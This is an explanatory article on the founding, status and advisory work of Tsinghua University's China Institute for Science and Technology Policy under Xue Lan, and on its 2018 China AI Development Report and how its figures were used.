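# The founding of Tsinghua's China Institute for Science and Technology Policy and its work on AI

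## What is CISTP, and when and how was it founded?

The China Institute for Science and Technology Policy (CISTP, in Chinese 清华大学中国科技政策研究中心) is a policy research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. It was founded in 2003 and is part of the university's School of Public Policy and Management (SPPM). Its staff study how governments fund, organise and regulate research and innovation, and advise Chinese government bodies on these questions. Xue Lan, a professor of public policy, is the director.

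The fullest public description of the centre comes from its own school, Tsinghua SPPM, in *China Institute for Science and Technology Policy at Tsinghua University* (2024). SPPM says the centre has more than 10 dedicated researchers and more than 40 research fellows. It lists four areas of research: the globalisation of science and technology; national innovation systems, meaning the firms, universities, laboratories and state bodies that together produce and spread new technology in a country; science and technology policy itself; and education strategy, including how universities are run. SPPM also says that a research centre at Zhejiang University of Technology ranked CISTP 21st among Chinese university think tanks in 2018, and first among those working on science and technology.

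Although artificial intelligence is not one of the four areas, people who follow AI governance (the laws, standards, institutions and norms that steer how AI is developed and used) come across CISTP mainly because of who runs it and because it released a report on AI in China in 2018. Xue, CISTP's director, chairs the expert committee on AI governance that advises the Chinese government and heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG). Schwarzman College, the Tsinghua college where Xue is now dean, lists all three posts in its profile *薛澜*. CISTP's deputy director, Liang Zheng, is also vice dean of I-AIIG, according to I-AIIG's *LIANG Zheng*.

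### Science policy and think tanks in China

Science and technology policy covers government decisions on funding, organising and regulating research and innovation. In *国家科技政策的协调与集成*, an article on coordinating such policy, Zhang Jiuqing treats it as a branch of public policy that turns the state's political, military and economic aims into rules of conduct for the people and organisations that do research. The state can act on the inputs to research, how it is carried out, its outputs, and how its results are used.

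Zhang traces the field to the Second World War. In Zhang's account, governments at first wanted science mainly for military and political ends, then used tax policy to encourage companies to do their own research and development, and later turned to spreading new technology through the economy. Zhang saw a new stage beginning, the building of national innovation systems, which CISTP lists as its second research area. China has reformed its own arrangements several times. Xue (2018), in *中国科技创新政策40年的回顾与反思*, a review of four decades of Chinese innovation policy, judges those reforms to be as broad and deep as those in any other part of Chinese life.

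A think tank does research to advise on policy. Early in his career, Xue Lan wrote an article, *美国的思想库及对中国的借鉴*, about American think tanks and what China might borrow from them. He defined a think tank as a stable and relatively independent research body with a good deal of freedom over its topics, methods and recommendations.

Chinese think tanks mostly belong to the state, the Communist Party or a university, so "relatively independent" should be read with some care. *International Relations Think Tanks* describes an early case from foreign affairs. The 1956 upheavals in Poland and Hungary shocked Mao Zedong, whose advisers had failed to predict them. Mao had Premier Zhou Enlai set up an Institute of International Relations to build up expertise, and Zhou's government placed it under the Foreign Ministry, one of the bodies its experts were supposed to inform.

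The Chinese state now promotes think tanks. On Think Tanks, a website about such organisations, links their recent growth in China to Party and government support, and quotes President Xi Jinping's call for "a new type of think tank with Chinese characteristics". The general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, then issued formal guidance. Tsinghua SPPM says it opened a Think Tank Research Center, which studies think tanks, in April 2018 in response to this guidance and Xi's directives. CISTP is much older than this campaign, having begun nine years before Xi became Party leader in 2012.

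### The founding in 2003

In its one sentence on the founding, SPPM says that CISTP began in 2003 as a "university affiliated research center", with the support of the Ministry of Science and Technology and the endorsement of Tsinghua University. The Ministry is the central government department responsible for science policy. Lingua Sinica's reference entry, *Ministry of Science and Technology of China*, traces it to a commission of 1958 that became a ministry in 1998. In 2003, the Ministry still managed individual research projects. When the government restructured it in 2023, officials said it would move away from that work.

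It is hard to know whether "support" meant a grant, a promise of commissioned studies, or little more than official goodwill. Commissioned work is plausible, given how the school as a whole earned its research money. By the end of 2011, Tsinghua SPPM had taken on nearly 1,000 projects worth 224 million yuan in total. More than 200 came from national ministries, and the school names the Ministry of Science and Technology among its clients. But these totals cover every centre in the school over more than a decade, so they do not show who paid for CISTP in its first year.

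The Ministry may have co-founded CISTP. Tsinghua SPPM's *About SPPM* says the school "co-initiated" research centres with central government agencies, in fields that include science and technology policy. CISTP may be one of these centres, but the passage names none. Where the school does write about CISTP by name, it says the Ministry "supported" the institute, which is the safer description.

SPPM's public accounts of the founding do not give the month, the first director or the first budget, and they mention no founding agreement or ceremony. Tsinghua's general pages on its research institutions do not supply these details either. This may be partly because the school office did not start its newsletter, an obvious place for an announcement, until August 2004, according to an editor's note in Tsinghua SPPM's *清华大学公共管理学院工作简报* (2009). Xue was director by June 2013, when Tsinghua SPPM's *清华大学中国科学技术政策研究中心学术沙龙*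 (2013), a seminar notice, gave him that title, but it is unclear whether he was the first.

No credible source gives a later founding year, and the centre's seminar series would be hard to reconcile with a founding in the 2010s. The June 2009 newsletter lists the 21st and 22nd seminars, by Philip Auerswald of George Mason University on creating social value and by the geographer Sun Yifei on learning in China's information technology industry. By October 2014 the series had reached its 74th session, which Tsinghua SPPM's *清华大学中国科学技术政策研究中心第74期学术沙龙* (2014) advertised as a talk on making science policy at the White House. One of the two commentators was Ji Fusheng, a retired official who had headed the Ministry's department for basic research and high technology. His presence is only modest evidence of a continuing tie to the Ministry, but it fits the account of the Ministry's early backing.

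### A university-level centre inside a school

Tsinghua founded SPPM in 2000, three years before CISTP, and the school describes itself as the first graduate school of public policy in China. It had government connections from the start through its first dean, Chen Qingtai, a former deputy director of the State Council's Development Research Center, which does policy research for the central government. In 2003, SPPM was among the first schools to obtain national "Level-1" authorisation in public administration, according to *School of Public Policy and Management*, an entry in the membership pages of the International Public Policy Association.

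For some years Xue headed both the school and the centre. The 2013 seminar notice lists Xue as director of CISTP and dean of SPPM. Zhu Xufeng is now the dean, according to Tsinghua University's "Meet the Deans" series, while Xue still directs the centre.

CISTP works inside SPPM but counts as a centre of the whole university. Tsinghua SPPM lists about two dozen such university-affiliated centres, on subjects from Taiwan to philanthropy, and Tsinghua University's *Prospective Researchers* puts the number of university-level research institutions at 426 at the end of 2025. SPPM's list also includes an institute for engineering strategy that the Chinese Academy of Engineering and Tsinghua co-founded in 2011. Tsinghua SPPM's *Institute for Chinese Development Strategy of Engineering & Technology, Tsinghua University* (2024) describes it as a university-level body that answers to Tsinghua's research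 office and has the support of SPPM. CISTP may well have a similar arrangement, but SPPM does not spell one out.

Tsinghua classifies its research institutions by who approved them. Some were approved by a government agency, some by Tsinghua alone, and others are based on a signed agreement between Tsinghua and an outside legal entity, such as a company or another university. Tsinghua does not state which category CISTP belongs to. The phrase "endorsement of Tsinghua University" suggests that the university approved the centre and the Ministry backed it, but this reading is tentative because the phrase is a translation and the classification is the current one.

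The university's charter gives a firmer idea of what the status means in practice. Under Tsinghua University's *清华大学章程* (2014), which the Ministry of Education approved in 2014 and last agreed to amend in December 2023, Tsinghua itself is the legal person. Research institutes and centres are parts of it, alongside colleges and departments. Three consequences follow for a body like CISTP:

- Staff: the university decides which internal bodies exist and how many people they have, and it hires, grades and pays the staff.
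- Money: accounting is central. Schools and centres manage funds at their own level, within a single university system.
- Oversight: the university's Party committee and its standing committee decide the internal structure, fill the important posts and approve the annual budget. The president runs the university under that committee's leadership.

These rules apply to all of Tsinghua and postdate CISTP's founding by more than a decade. They also allow staffing arrangements to vary below the leadership. The 2009 newsletter records other SPPM centres hiring people outside the state payroll, including an administrative secretary for the Taiwan institute and an international project manager for the centre on clean government. Academics can also hold several posts at once. Liang is a professor in SPPM, a research fellow and deputy director at CISTP, and vice dean of I-AIIG. Such overlaps probably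 explain much of the gap between CISTP's ten or so dedicated researchers and its forty-odd fellows, though SPPM gives no breakdown.

University-level status does not make a centre permanent. According to Tsinghua University's *Joint Research Institutes*, the institutes that Tsinghua runs with companies have five-year terms at university level and three-year terms at department level. The company supplies the research funds and a joint committee allocates them. The effect of fixed terms shows in Tsinghua's list of the research institutions it had closed by April 2020, many of which opened in 2000 and closed in 2005. CISTP has lasted more than twenty years, and nothing suggests that it ever worked under this kind of arrangement with a company.

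CISTP clearly has the stability that Xue's old definition of a think tank requires, but it is less independent than the American model he was describing, because the Party committee of its parent university controls senior appointments and the budget. The charter also grants teachers academic freedom under the law and the right to pursue research on their own initiative. These provisions protect individual scholars but do not give a centre its own board or budget.

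### Two centres with similar names

Two other Tsinghua centres attached to SPPM have names that are easily confused with CISTP's, especially in English. The older is the Center for Science, Technology, and Education Policy (CSTEP), which dates from April 2006. *Center for Science, Technology & Education Policy Set up*, a university news item by Li, reports that Tsinghua's president, Gu Binglin, and Ni Weidou, chairman of the Ministry of Education's science and technology commission, attended the inauguration on 25 April. The ministry sponsors CSTEP as a base for "soft science", the Chinese term for research meant to inform policy and management.

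CISTP and CSTEP both study education strategy and advise government. Tsinghua SPPM's *Center for Science, Technology, and Education Policy, Tsinghua University* (2024), however, lists a second mission for CSTEP, which is to train future leaders in policy research and management. CSTEP's research areas also include the governance of an "intelligent society" and the quantitative study of policy documents, neither of which is on CISTP's list. A reader looking for Tsinghua's work on AI and society could easily credit one centre with the other's output.

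The Center for Science and Technology Development and Governance is much younger than CISTP, and its founding is much better documented. Tsinghua founded it jointly with the China Association for Science and Technology, the national umbrella body for scientific societies, and inaugurated it on 16 January 2019. Tsinghua SPPM's *Inaugural Ceremony Held for Center for Science and Technology Development and Governance* (2019) names the speakers, among them Xu Nanping, a vice minister of science and technology. It also describes a meeting before the ceremony, where a leading group co-chaired by Tsinghua's president, Qiu Yong, approved the centre's constitution and settled its work plan.

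This centre focuses more on ethics than CISTP does. Tsinghua SPPM's *Center for Science & Technology Development and Governance, Tsinghua University* (2024) lists ethical risk assessment, frameworks for bioethics and digital ethics, and ways for the public to take part in decisions about science. The centre works with SPPM and Tsinghua's schools of social sciences and life sciences.

SPPM has not always written CISTP's Chinese name the same way. The 2009 newsletter shortens it to 中国科技政策中心, and the 2013 notice uses both the usual form and a longer one, 中国科学技术政策研究中心, which writes "science and technology" in full. All three names refer to the centre that Xue directs.

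## What was CISTP set up to do, and how has it worked under Xue Lan?

CISTP's stated job is to help the Chinese state reach goals it has already chosen. Tsinghua SPPM says the centre "dedicates itself to supporting China's strategic priorities", which include innovation-driven growth, sustainable development, and developing the country through science and education. CISTP also aims to be a leading institute for research on science and technology strategy. Its stated mandate does not include scrutinising the government or informing the public, roles that many think tanks elsewhere claim.

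### The four research areas

SPPM describes the four research areas in general terms. Xue's publications, listed in Tsinghua University's *XUE Lan*, give a better idea of the work, but the list does not separate what he did at CISTP from the rest.

CISTP's research on the globalisation of science and technology covers how companies, universities and research institutions work across borders. In 2012, Xue and Liang Zheng published an article with Jian Wang on the research and development that multinational companies do in China. The centre also studies national innovation systems, comparing countries' models and examining scientific talent, technical standards and intellectual property. Xue and Nancy Forbes used the national innovation systems framework in 2006 to ask whether China would become a science and technology superpower by 2020.

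The third area, science and technology policy, covers the tools governments use and how they carry out policies. CISTP is particularly interested in how a country can promote "independent innovation", roughly the ability to develop its own technology, while keeping its economy open to the world. Its work on education strategy deals with university management, the growth of research universities and international projects. In this area, Xue co-wrote a 2007 book on how Chinese universities should cooperate with foreign ones in science.

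CISTP's small core staff depends on its research fellows and outside contacts to cover all this. SPPM says that CISTP has organised or joined academic activities with five foreign institutions: the Belfer Center at Harvard, the Science Policy Research Unit at the University of Sussex, the Industrial Performance Center at MIT, a Stanford programme on regional innovation, and the RAND Corporation. That could mean anything from a long research project to a shared conference, though the five are usually called partners.

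### Xue Lan's career

Xue trained in the United States in a field close to CISTP's subject. According to Tsinghua University's *Lan Xue*, he earned a doctorate in engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University in 1991 and then was an assistant professor at George Washington University. He returned to China in 1996 to teach at Tsinghua and published a historical study of China's innovation reforms the next year.

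Xue helped run SPPM from 2000, first as associate dean, then as executive associate dean, and from 2008 to 2018 as dean. He was therefore already one of the school's leaders when CISTP opened, and may well have helped set it up. Tsinghua's biographies of Xue give no start date for his directorship of CISTP, so the seminar notice of June 2013 is the earliest firm evidence of it.

Xue has unusually good access to China's leaders. He is a counsellor of the State Council, and he lectured to the Politburo, the Party's top leadership group, in 2003 and 2011. The Politburo regularly holds study sessions with outside speakers, which last around two hours and have taken place every 40 days on average. *A Hundred Think Tanks Bloom in China*, a 2016 collection of essays introduced by Godement, describes how the sessions work. Analysts usually date the system to December 2002, so Xue's first lecture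 came within about a year of its start.

The 2011 lecture was about "strategic emerging industries", new sectors that the government wanted to promote. Xue gave it with Feng Fei of the State Council's Development Research Center. Tsinghua University (2011) reported that they began with how such industries were developing worldwide and what other governments were doing to help them. According to Jamestown Foundation's *The CCP's Shifting Priorities*, science sessions under Hu Jintao, Party leader until 2012, often covered broad topics like this one, while those under Xi Jinping have become more technical.

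It is hard to know how much influence a lecture like this brings. Some Chinese analysts think the sessions increasingly let experts shape the policy agenda. But the University of Nottingham's *Collective Study Sessions of the Politburo* argues that the sessions do much more than inform policy, so an invitation does not prove that the leaders wanted advice or took it. The lectures are also more evidence of Xue's standing than of CISTP's. SPPM mentions them on the centre's page as part of his biography.

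### Advisory work before AI

SPPM says that CISTP has "undertaken or participated in" research for several national projects. This wording could mean either a leading or a minor role in any given project.

The best known is the National Medium- and Long-Term Science and Technology Development Plan, which set China's research priorities for 2006 to 2020. *Transition from STI Policy to Innovation Policy* (Xue, 2022) places it in the third of four waves of reform. In the first, in the mid-1980s, the government gave public research institutes incentives to work for the economy. In the second, in the late 1990s, it reorganised the institutions. The third came with the plan and promoted "indigenous innovation", meaning technology developed in China. The fourth, since 2013, has had the slogan "innovation-driven development". CISTP contributed to the studies behind the plan. Liang Zheng also took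 part in this "strategic research", according to Georgetown University's profile of him. Neither Georgetown nor SPPM identifies a passage or target in the plan that came from CISTP.

The Law on Science and Technology Progress is China's basic statute on how the state supports and manages research. The national legislature passed it in 1993 and revised it in 2007 and 2021. SPPM credits CISTP with "revision research" but does not give a year, and the research could have been for either revision, since both came after the centre's founding. Such research normally informs the people drafting a law, so SPPM's description is weak evidence that CISTP wrote any of it.

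CISTP also worked with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, on a review of China's innovation policy, which the OECD published in 2008. SPPM calls the work "collaborative" without saying who did what. Sources disagree about Xue's role in a 2011 book, *Reviews of Innovation Policy: China*. Tsinghua's English list of his publications names Xue, Xielin Liu and Rongping Mu as its authors, but the Chinese list in Baidu Baike, an online encyclopedia, describes them as translators of the OECD's report. Xue helped bring the review to Chinese readers, but it is much less clear how much of the original analysis came from CISTP.

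SPPM's remaining example is the national medium- and long-term plan for education, which fits CISTP's fourth research area. The centre's staff have also done advisory work abroad. Xue sits on an advisory group to the OECD's science directorate, and Liang was involved in the US-China Innovation Dialogue, which ran from 2010 to 2016. Xue has since called for the two countries to reopen such channels, including talks between think tanks.

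This is a respectable record of access to policymaking over two decades. It is a poor basis for measuring influence, because nearly all of it comes from the university or the people involved, and no one has published the advice.

### The "new-type think tanks"

CISTP had been advising the government for about a decade when the central authorities began to promote think tanks as national policy. In May 2013 Vice Premier Liu Yandong told a seminar in Beijing that universities should become "consultants to decision-makers and evaluators of policies", as Beijing Review (2014) reported. In October 2014 Xi Jinping complained that Chinese think tanks lacked international reputation and influence. The authorities issued formal guidance in January 2015, calling for expert staff, long-term research, sustainable funding and more exchanges with foreign institutions.

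The government had reasons for wanting outside advice. Hayward (2018), in *The rise of China's new-type think tanks*, explains that researchers inside government were good at gathering data and drafting speeches but had little reason to suggest anything unconventional, because they could be passed over for promotion if they did. They passed ideas up to their superiors and seldom debated them with outsiders. Officials also complained that Chinese negotiators kept losing out to foreign counterparts with better-trained advisers.

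The authorities planned to approve 50 to 100 new-type think tanks by 2020 and named the first 25 in December 2015. According to Hayward, these were to be affiliated with the Party's Central Propaganda Department, which would pass their reports uncensored to the top leaders. The 25 included Tsinghua's Institute for Contemporary China Studies, under the economist Hu Angang, but not CISTP. The new policy still raised demand for the kind of work CISTP did.

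The policy came with tighter political control. Pascal Abb, writing in the collection that Godement introduces, says official warnings against spreading "Western values" discouraged policy debate. Abb also describes a 2016 rule that limited Chinese academics' trips abroad to five days per country, which made serious fieldwork overseas practically impossible. SPPM does not say how CISTP dealt with the limit, but it would be awkward for any centre that studies globalisation and works with universities in Britain and the United States.

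Rankings also mattered more in this period. A University of Pennsylvania ranking placed Chinese think tanks rather low in 2008 and set off a debate about how to improve them, according to On Think Tanks' *How does a think tank policy come about?* (2016), which summarises a paper by Xue and Zhu Xufeng. On Think Tanks adds that the ranking measures visibility better than quality.

The *Chinese University Think Tank Development Report* from Zhejiang University of Technology ranked CISTP first in science and technology in 2018, so one university was judging others. SPPM reports the ranking without giving the scoring method or the number of think tanks compared. The result suggests that CISTP was well regarded among Chinese universities, but it probably does not support a much stronger conclusion.

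### How independent can CISTP be?

Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Think-Tank Great Leap Forward* says that university think tanks have more freedom in research and advocacy than government ones, but that the state runs most universities, so their think tanks lack flexibility in signing contracts and hiring researchers. Xue raised a related problem in his 2022 presentation, which lists the management of "public service units", the legal category that includes China's state universities, among the reforms that China has yet to complete.

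Critics also object to how Chinese think tanks measure success. The usual measure is the *pishi*, a comment that a leader writes on an internal report. The Council on Foreign Relations says that many institutes pay researchers for these comments, and that some reportedly count them as publications. The South China Morning Post opinion piece *China's think tanks overflow* argues that think tanks have come to value such comments more than publishing their reports, and so rarely criticise government decisions. This criticism seems to apply at least partly to CISTP, since Tsinghua SPPM cites "commendations from China's central and Beijing municipal leaders" as evidence of the centre's influence. Advice that pleases leaders can still be good, but a centre that counts commendations has a reason to avoid unwelcome conclusions.

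In *Embracing scientific decision making*, Xue, Zhu and Han (2018) argue that Chinese think tanks kept growing after 2013, even as Party control seemed to tighten, because officials had come to value them more. They attribute this to the growing complexity of China's problems and to its fragmented decision-making system, in which ministries and regions each handle part of a problem and bargain with one another. Leaders therefore have good reason to want outside advice. Scholars used to explain the fortunes of think tanks by ideology, saying they grew when the Party relaxed its control and shrank when it tightened, but Xue, Zhu and Han point out that this cannot explain the growth after 2013.

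This account convincingly explains why the government wanted more think tanks, but it does not answer the critics, since a government can want more advice and still discourage public dissent. Xue and Zhu also have a stake in the policy's success, as well as knowledge that outsiders lack. They credit Chinese research on think tanks since the 1990s, including Xue's early article on American think tanks, with helping to bring about the policy. Zhu now directs SPPM's Think Tank Research Center, whose work includes evaluating think tanks, and Tsinghua University lists Xue as a special adviser there.

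Whether CISTP is independent depends on the definition. Hayward reports Zhu's view that a think tank is independent if it has its own legal personality and serves the public interest rather than a parent organisation. CISTP does not meet the first condition, because the university's charter makes Tsinghua the legal person. A Chinese classification also counts university research organisations as "semi-official" think tanks, and the Jamestown Foundation's *Building Think Tanks with Chinese Characteristics* regards that classification as nearly official.

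Hu Angang's test suits a university centre better. The test is whether researchers can choose their topics, carry out the work and publish the results on their own. CISTP does fairly well by this standard in its academic research, which has appeared in international journals such as *Research Policy*. But for commissioned work, Hayward says that government bureaus put forward more than a hundred topics for think tanks to choose from, and that researchers need permission to publish what they find. If CISTP's advisory projects ran under similar rules, that would help explain why so little of the work is public.

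Several scholars Hayward interviewed defended this secrecy, saying it let them criticise policy freely. One claimed to have urged top leaders to rein in corruption within the Politburo. This may be true, but outsiders cannot check it, and criticism made in private adds nothing to public debate. *Think tanks with Chinese characteristics* (2023), a review of five books by Chinese think-tank scholars and practitioners, finds that think tanks have grown in number and improved in quality, but concludes that China still lacks a competitive market for ideas.

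Hayward also warns against comparing Chinese think tanks with an idealised Western model. American think tanks depend on donors, politicians and the media, and these ties limit what they can say. Her example is RAND, one of CISTP's foreign contacts, which she says became a non-profit corporation to disguise its close links with the US Air Force. The comparison is useful, but an American think tank that loses a donor can look for another, while CISTP has no alternative to the university that houses it.

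Xue criticises Chinese policy in public, within limits. In a 2022 presentation, he listed as "regrets" that China still trails the leaders in critical technologies, has few strong brands and has fairly low productivity. These are substantial complaints about the results of policies that CISTP helped to research, but he makes them as an adviser who accepts the government's goals and wants it to do better at reaching them.

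## How did CISTP come to work on AI, and what did its 2018 report find?

CISTP released its *China AI Development Report 2018* a year after the Chinese government made artificial intelligence a national priority. The report compared China with other countries on research, companies, investment and skilled people. Newspapers and foreign analysts cited its figures but often left out the definitions needed to understand them.

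### The 2017 AI plan

The State Council released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. Creemers, Webster and colleagues translated it into English within two weeks (*Full Translation*, 2017). The plan called for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies by 2025, and become the world's "primary AI innovation center" by 2030. It also set a minimum size for the core AI industry at each stage: 150 billion yuan, then 400 billion, then 1 trillion.

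The government set the same deadlines for law and ethics. It wanted ethical norms and regulations in some areas by 2020, a first set of AI laws and the ability to assess and control security risks by 2025, and a fuller legal system by 2030. It also called for research on privacy and on who bears civil or criminal responsibility when AI causes harm. Self-driving vehicles and service robots would come first because they were closest to everyday use.

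For safety, the State Council proposed two levels of supervision, with regulators holding designers accountable and overseeing how people use the products. It wanted tests of an AI system's risk, uncertainty and interpretability, and tougher penalties for abusing data. Officials were to concentrate on employment in the near term and social ethics in the long term. China would also take part in the global governance of AI and study common problems such as "robot alienation", which apparently means robots slipping out of human control.

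These passages are a small part of a document mostly about research and industry. Even the section on law and ethics is about norms "that promote the development of AI", according to its heading as translated by Creemers and his fellow translators. Still, the government had set a timetable for AI regulation when few countries had one.

The plan also created work for institutes like CISTP. The State Council placed the office responsible for carrying it out in the Ministry of Science and Technology, which had supported CISTP's founding. The State Council also asked for annual and mid-term assessments and gave an instruction that Creemers and colleagues translate as "support all kinds of think tanks to launch research on major AI questions". To tell whether China was approaching a "world-leading" level, officials needed to compare its papers, patents, companies and researchers with those of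 other countries. This kind of work was familiar to CISTP, which already studied national innovation systems.

Political interest grew quickly after the plan came out. Xi Jinping mentioned AI in his report to the Party congress in October 2017, and in January 2018 Beijing announced a large AI park, according to New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*. In November 2017 the Ministry of Science and Technology chose Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and the speech-recognition company iFlyTek as the first "national champions" in AI, Deng reported in *China's AI industry gets the most funding, but lags the US*.

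### AI work before the report

Neither Tsinghua nor CISTP seems to have explained publicly why the institute took up AI. The most likely reason is the 2017 AI plan, given the timing and the Ministry's part in both the plan and the institute. Xue's 2011 lecture to the Politburo on strategic emerging industries set some precedent, but earlier CISTP studies of AI or robotics are hard to find.

On 28 April 2018, a few months before the report appeared, CISTP's school, SPPM, held a forum in Beijing called "Global Governance of AI" with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. According to *Prof. Jiang Yu gave talk at International Forum “Global Governance of AI”* (2018), a notice from the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences (UCAS), scholars from China, Canada, India and Singapore and businesspeople from Tencent and the ride-hailing company DiDi were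 among the speakers, who discussed legal, ethical and social questions. The notice credits SPPM with the event and does not mention CISTP.

On 18 July, five days after the report's release, CISTP's deputy director, Liang Zheng, hosted a related talk by Dieter Ernst, a senior fellow at CIGI who had studied China's AI strategy. Tsinghua University's *China’s Push into Artificial Intelligence* (2018) summarises his argument that China's pool of data was growing rapidly but data quality lagged far behind. A former senior engineer at China's national standards institute commented on the talk.

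### The release in Chinese and English

Xue presented the report at a press conference and symposium at Tsinghua on 13 July 2018. According to Tsinghua University (2018), Li Guojie, a former director of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' computing institute, gave an invited lecture on speeding up China's own innovation in AI. Zhang Jing'an, a former member of the Party leadership group of the Ministry of Science and Technology, gave another on AI from a global perspective. Zhang's presence is another small sign of the institute's tie to the Ministry.

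Xue told the audience that the report used "first-hand data with high reliability". Tsinghua's announcement names no co-authors or data suppliers, so this claim is difficult to judge. At least some of the material probably came from outside. CISTP identified highly cited papers using Essential Science Indicators, a commercial database. Its count of Chinese AI companies, 1,011, also appears in South China Morning Post's *Huawei commits to ‘huge investment’ in top AI talent*, which attributes it to a report that the investment firm Sequoia China released in August 2018. Sequoia may have taken the number from CISTP, or both may have used the same database.

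The English version followed on 27 September at Schwarzman College, where Xue had become dean. The invitation, Schwarzman College's *中国人工智能发展报告2018发布暨高端国际对话会* (2018), describes four parts of the report: technology, market applications, policy and social impact. Xue was to present the report before a panel with executives from Siemens, Hitachi and Microsoft Research Asia and possibly someone from SenseTime, a Chinese computer vision company. Everyone on the planned panel came from industry, which was a narrow choice for a report that also dealt with policy and social impact. Tsinghua University listed the launch in its news on 10 October.

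### What CISTP found

CISTP valued China's 2017 AI market at 23.7 billion yuan, about $3.5 billion. This was 67% more than in 2016, according to *China Busiest in Mapping AI Patents*, a China IP News article on the website of China's patent office. More than four-fifths of the market was in software that interprets images, speech and text. Computer vision made up 34.9%, voice technology 24.8% and natural language processing 21.9%, according to Synced's *New Report Says Chinese AI is Rich in Funding* (2018).

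The institute expected the market to grow by 75% in 2018. That would have brought it to about 41.5 billion yuan, still far below the State Council's goal of 150 billion for 2020. Reaching the goal would then have taken growth of about 90% a year for two more years. This shows how ambitious the plan was, though the comparison is rough because CISTP and the State Council may have defined the industry differently.

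China had 1,011 AI companies in June 2018 and the United States had 2,028. Synced gives the Chinese total as more than 1,100, which may be a mistake or come from a different count in the report. Most of the Chinese companies were in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong. China Daily's *China's AI industry gains momentum* puts China's share of world AI investment at 60% from 2013 to the first quarter of 2018.

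China also published the most AI research papers of any country, and its share of the world total rose from 4.26% in 1997 to 27.68%. In patents it was slightly ahead of the United States and Japan, and the three together held 74% of the world total. The biggest applicants were IBM, Microsoft and Samsung, and State Grid, China's state-owned electricity company, was fourth.

The policy part of the report covered both national and local government. Synced lists six themes in China's AI policies: manufacturing, innovation, the Internet of Things, "Internet+" (the use of the internet in older industries), big data, and research and development. Provinces had different priorities. Guangdong concentrated on manufacturing and robotics, while Jiangsu focused more on infrastructure and cloud computing.

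The part on social impact received much less attention. China Daily described the report as covering technology, talent, markets and policy, and didn't mention social impact. The press was drawn to rankings, so its coverage doesn't reliably show how much CISTP wrote about AI's effects on society.

### Who counts as an AI researcher?

CISTP found that China had 18,232 AI researchers, or "talents", at the end of 2017. This was 8.9% of the world total, second to the American share of 13.9%. These figures imply that there were about 205,000 AI researchers worldwide, including about 28,500 in the United States.

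*Who Is Winning the AI Race* (Castro, McLaughlin and Chivot, 2019), which compares China, the United States and the European Union, uses the same Chinese figure and gives 28,536 for the United States. The American figure fits the calculation. It also suggests that Synced was wrong to report the American share as 13.2%, which would be only about 27,000 people.

Castro and colleagues explain that a researcher in these data is anyone who published a journal article or had a patent on an AI topic between 2007 and 2017. This includes someone who co-wrote a single article in 2008 and then left the field, but not an engineer who built AI products without publishing or patenting. Read literally, the definition also excludes people who published only at conferences, where much of the best AI research appears.

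Other definitions produce very different totals. The journalist Chen reported that Tencent Research Institute, part of the Chinese internet company, estimated in 2017 that there were about 300,000 people in AI worldwide, nearly 50% more than CISTP's data imply. The two organisations were probably counting different groups of people, so dividing CISTP's 18,232 for China by Tencent's 300,000, which gives 6%, would not reliably measure China's share of the world's AI talent.

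China's position relative to the United States also depends on the measure. CISTP identified top researchers by the h-index, which combines how much a person has published with how often others cite it. Someone with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each. Castro and colleagues compared this measure with a count of leading researchers at academic conferences, and also adjusted the totals for the size of each country's workforce.

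| Measure | China | United States | China as a share of the US figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2017 | 18,232 | 28,536 | 64% |
| Top AI researchers by h-index, 2017 | 977 | 5,158 | 19% |
| Top AI researchers by conference record, 2018 | 2,525 | 10,295 | 25% |
| AI researchers per million workers, 2017 | 23.2 | 173.1 | 13% |

China looks fairly close to the United States on the first measure and far behind on the others. About 5% of the Chinese researchers were in the top group by h-index, compared with 18% of the Americans. China ranks second only if European countries are counted separately. The European Union, which then included Britain, had an estimated 43,064 researchers, more than either China or the United States.

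### Criticisms of China and advice to the government

CISTP found that China lacked truly original research, especially in basic science, and was stronger in applications than in hardware and algorithms. China IP News adds that Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent trailed IBM, Microsoft, Samsung and Google in both papers and patents. Many discoveries made in universities and research institutes did not reach the market.

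The institute also criticised Chinese companies for holding fewer AI patents than universities and research institutes. The gap was small by one measure, with universities and research institutes accounting for 52% of the top 30 patent owners (apparently within China) and companies for 48%. The comparison with IBM and Microsoft is stronger evidence that Chinese companies were behind.

Most of these criticisms were already official views. In its 2017 AI plan, the State Council admitted that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and that it had far too few leading researchers. CISTP added numbers and international comparisons to this diagnosis, which was useful to officials and did not challenge them.

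Based on this diagnosis, CISTP advised the government to strengthen basic research, attract top researchers, encourage universities to work with industry and help companies become the main source of innovation. It also recommended that China help build a system of global AI governance, so that it would have a say in future technology, risk prevention and ethical norms. The State Council had already promised to take part in global governance, but this recommendation connects a report mostly about industrial strength with Xue and Liang's later work on governance.

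### How others used the figures

Foreign coverage often turned the report into a story about competition with the United States. Axios (2018) wrote that two-thirds of global AI investment "today" went to China, threatening America's "tenuous AI lead". Other outlets gave CISTP's figure as 60% over more than five years, so Axios seems to have rounded up and presented a multi-year total as the current share. It also reported that China had only one-fifth as many top researchers as the United States. Like China Daily, Axios credited the report to Tsinghua University without mentioning CISTP, which may be one reason the institute is less well known than the report's findings.

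The 60% figure is hard to reconcile with later data. Castro and colleagues found that Chinese AI start-ups received $13.5 billion in venture capital and private equity in 2017 and 2018, while American ones received $16.9 billion. Chinese start-ups were ahead in 2017, but not in 2016 or 2018. The difference in period probably explains only part of the gap. CISTP counted "investment and financing" in AI companies, which may include much more than money for start-ups, and a few very large deals could have greatly affected the total.

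Company counts vary just as much. CISTP found half as many AI companies in China as in the United States. Castro and colleagues found just over a quarter as many AI start-ups in 2017, with 383 in China and 1,393 in the United States. Among firms that had raised more than $1 million, they counted 224 Chinese and 1,727 American. China therefore seems to have had many young or small AI companies, some of which may have had only a loose connection to AI.

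Patent totals are another weak basis for ranking countries, because they count minor and important patents equally. Castro and colleagues found 691 highly cited families of AI patents from China and 28,031 from the United States, in data going back to 1960. This long period favours the United States, which started earlier, and recent patents have had less time to be cited. But the difference is so large that China's narrow lead in total patents is weak evidence of which country had the more valuable inventions.

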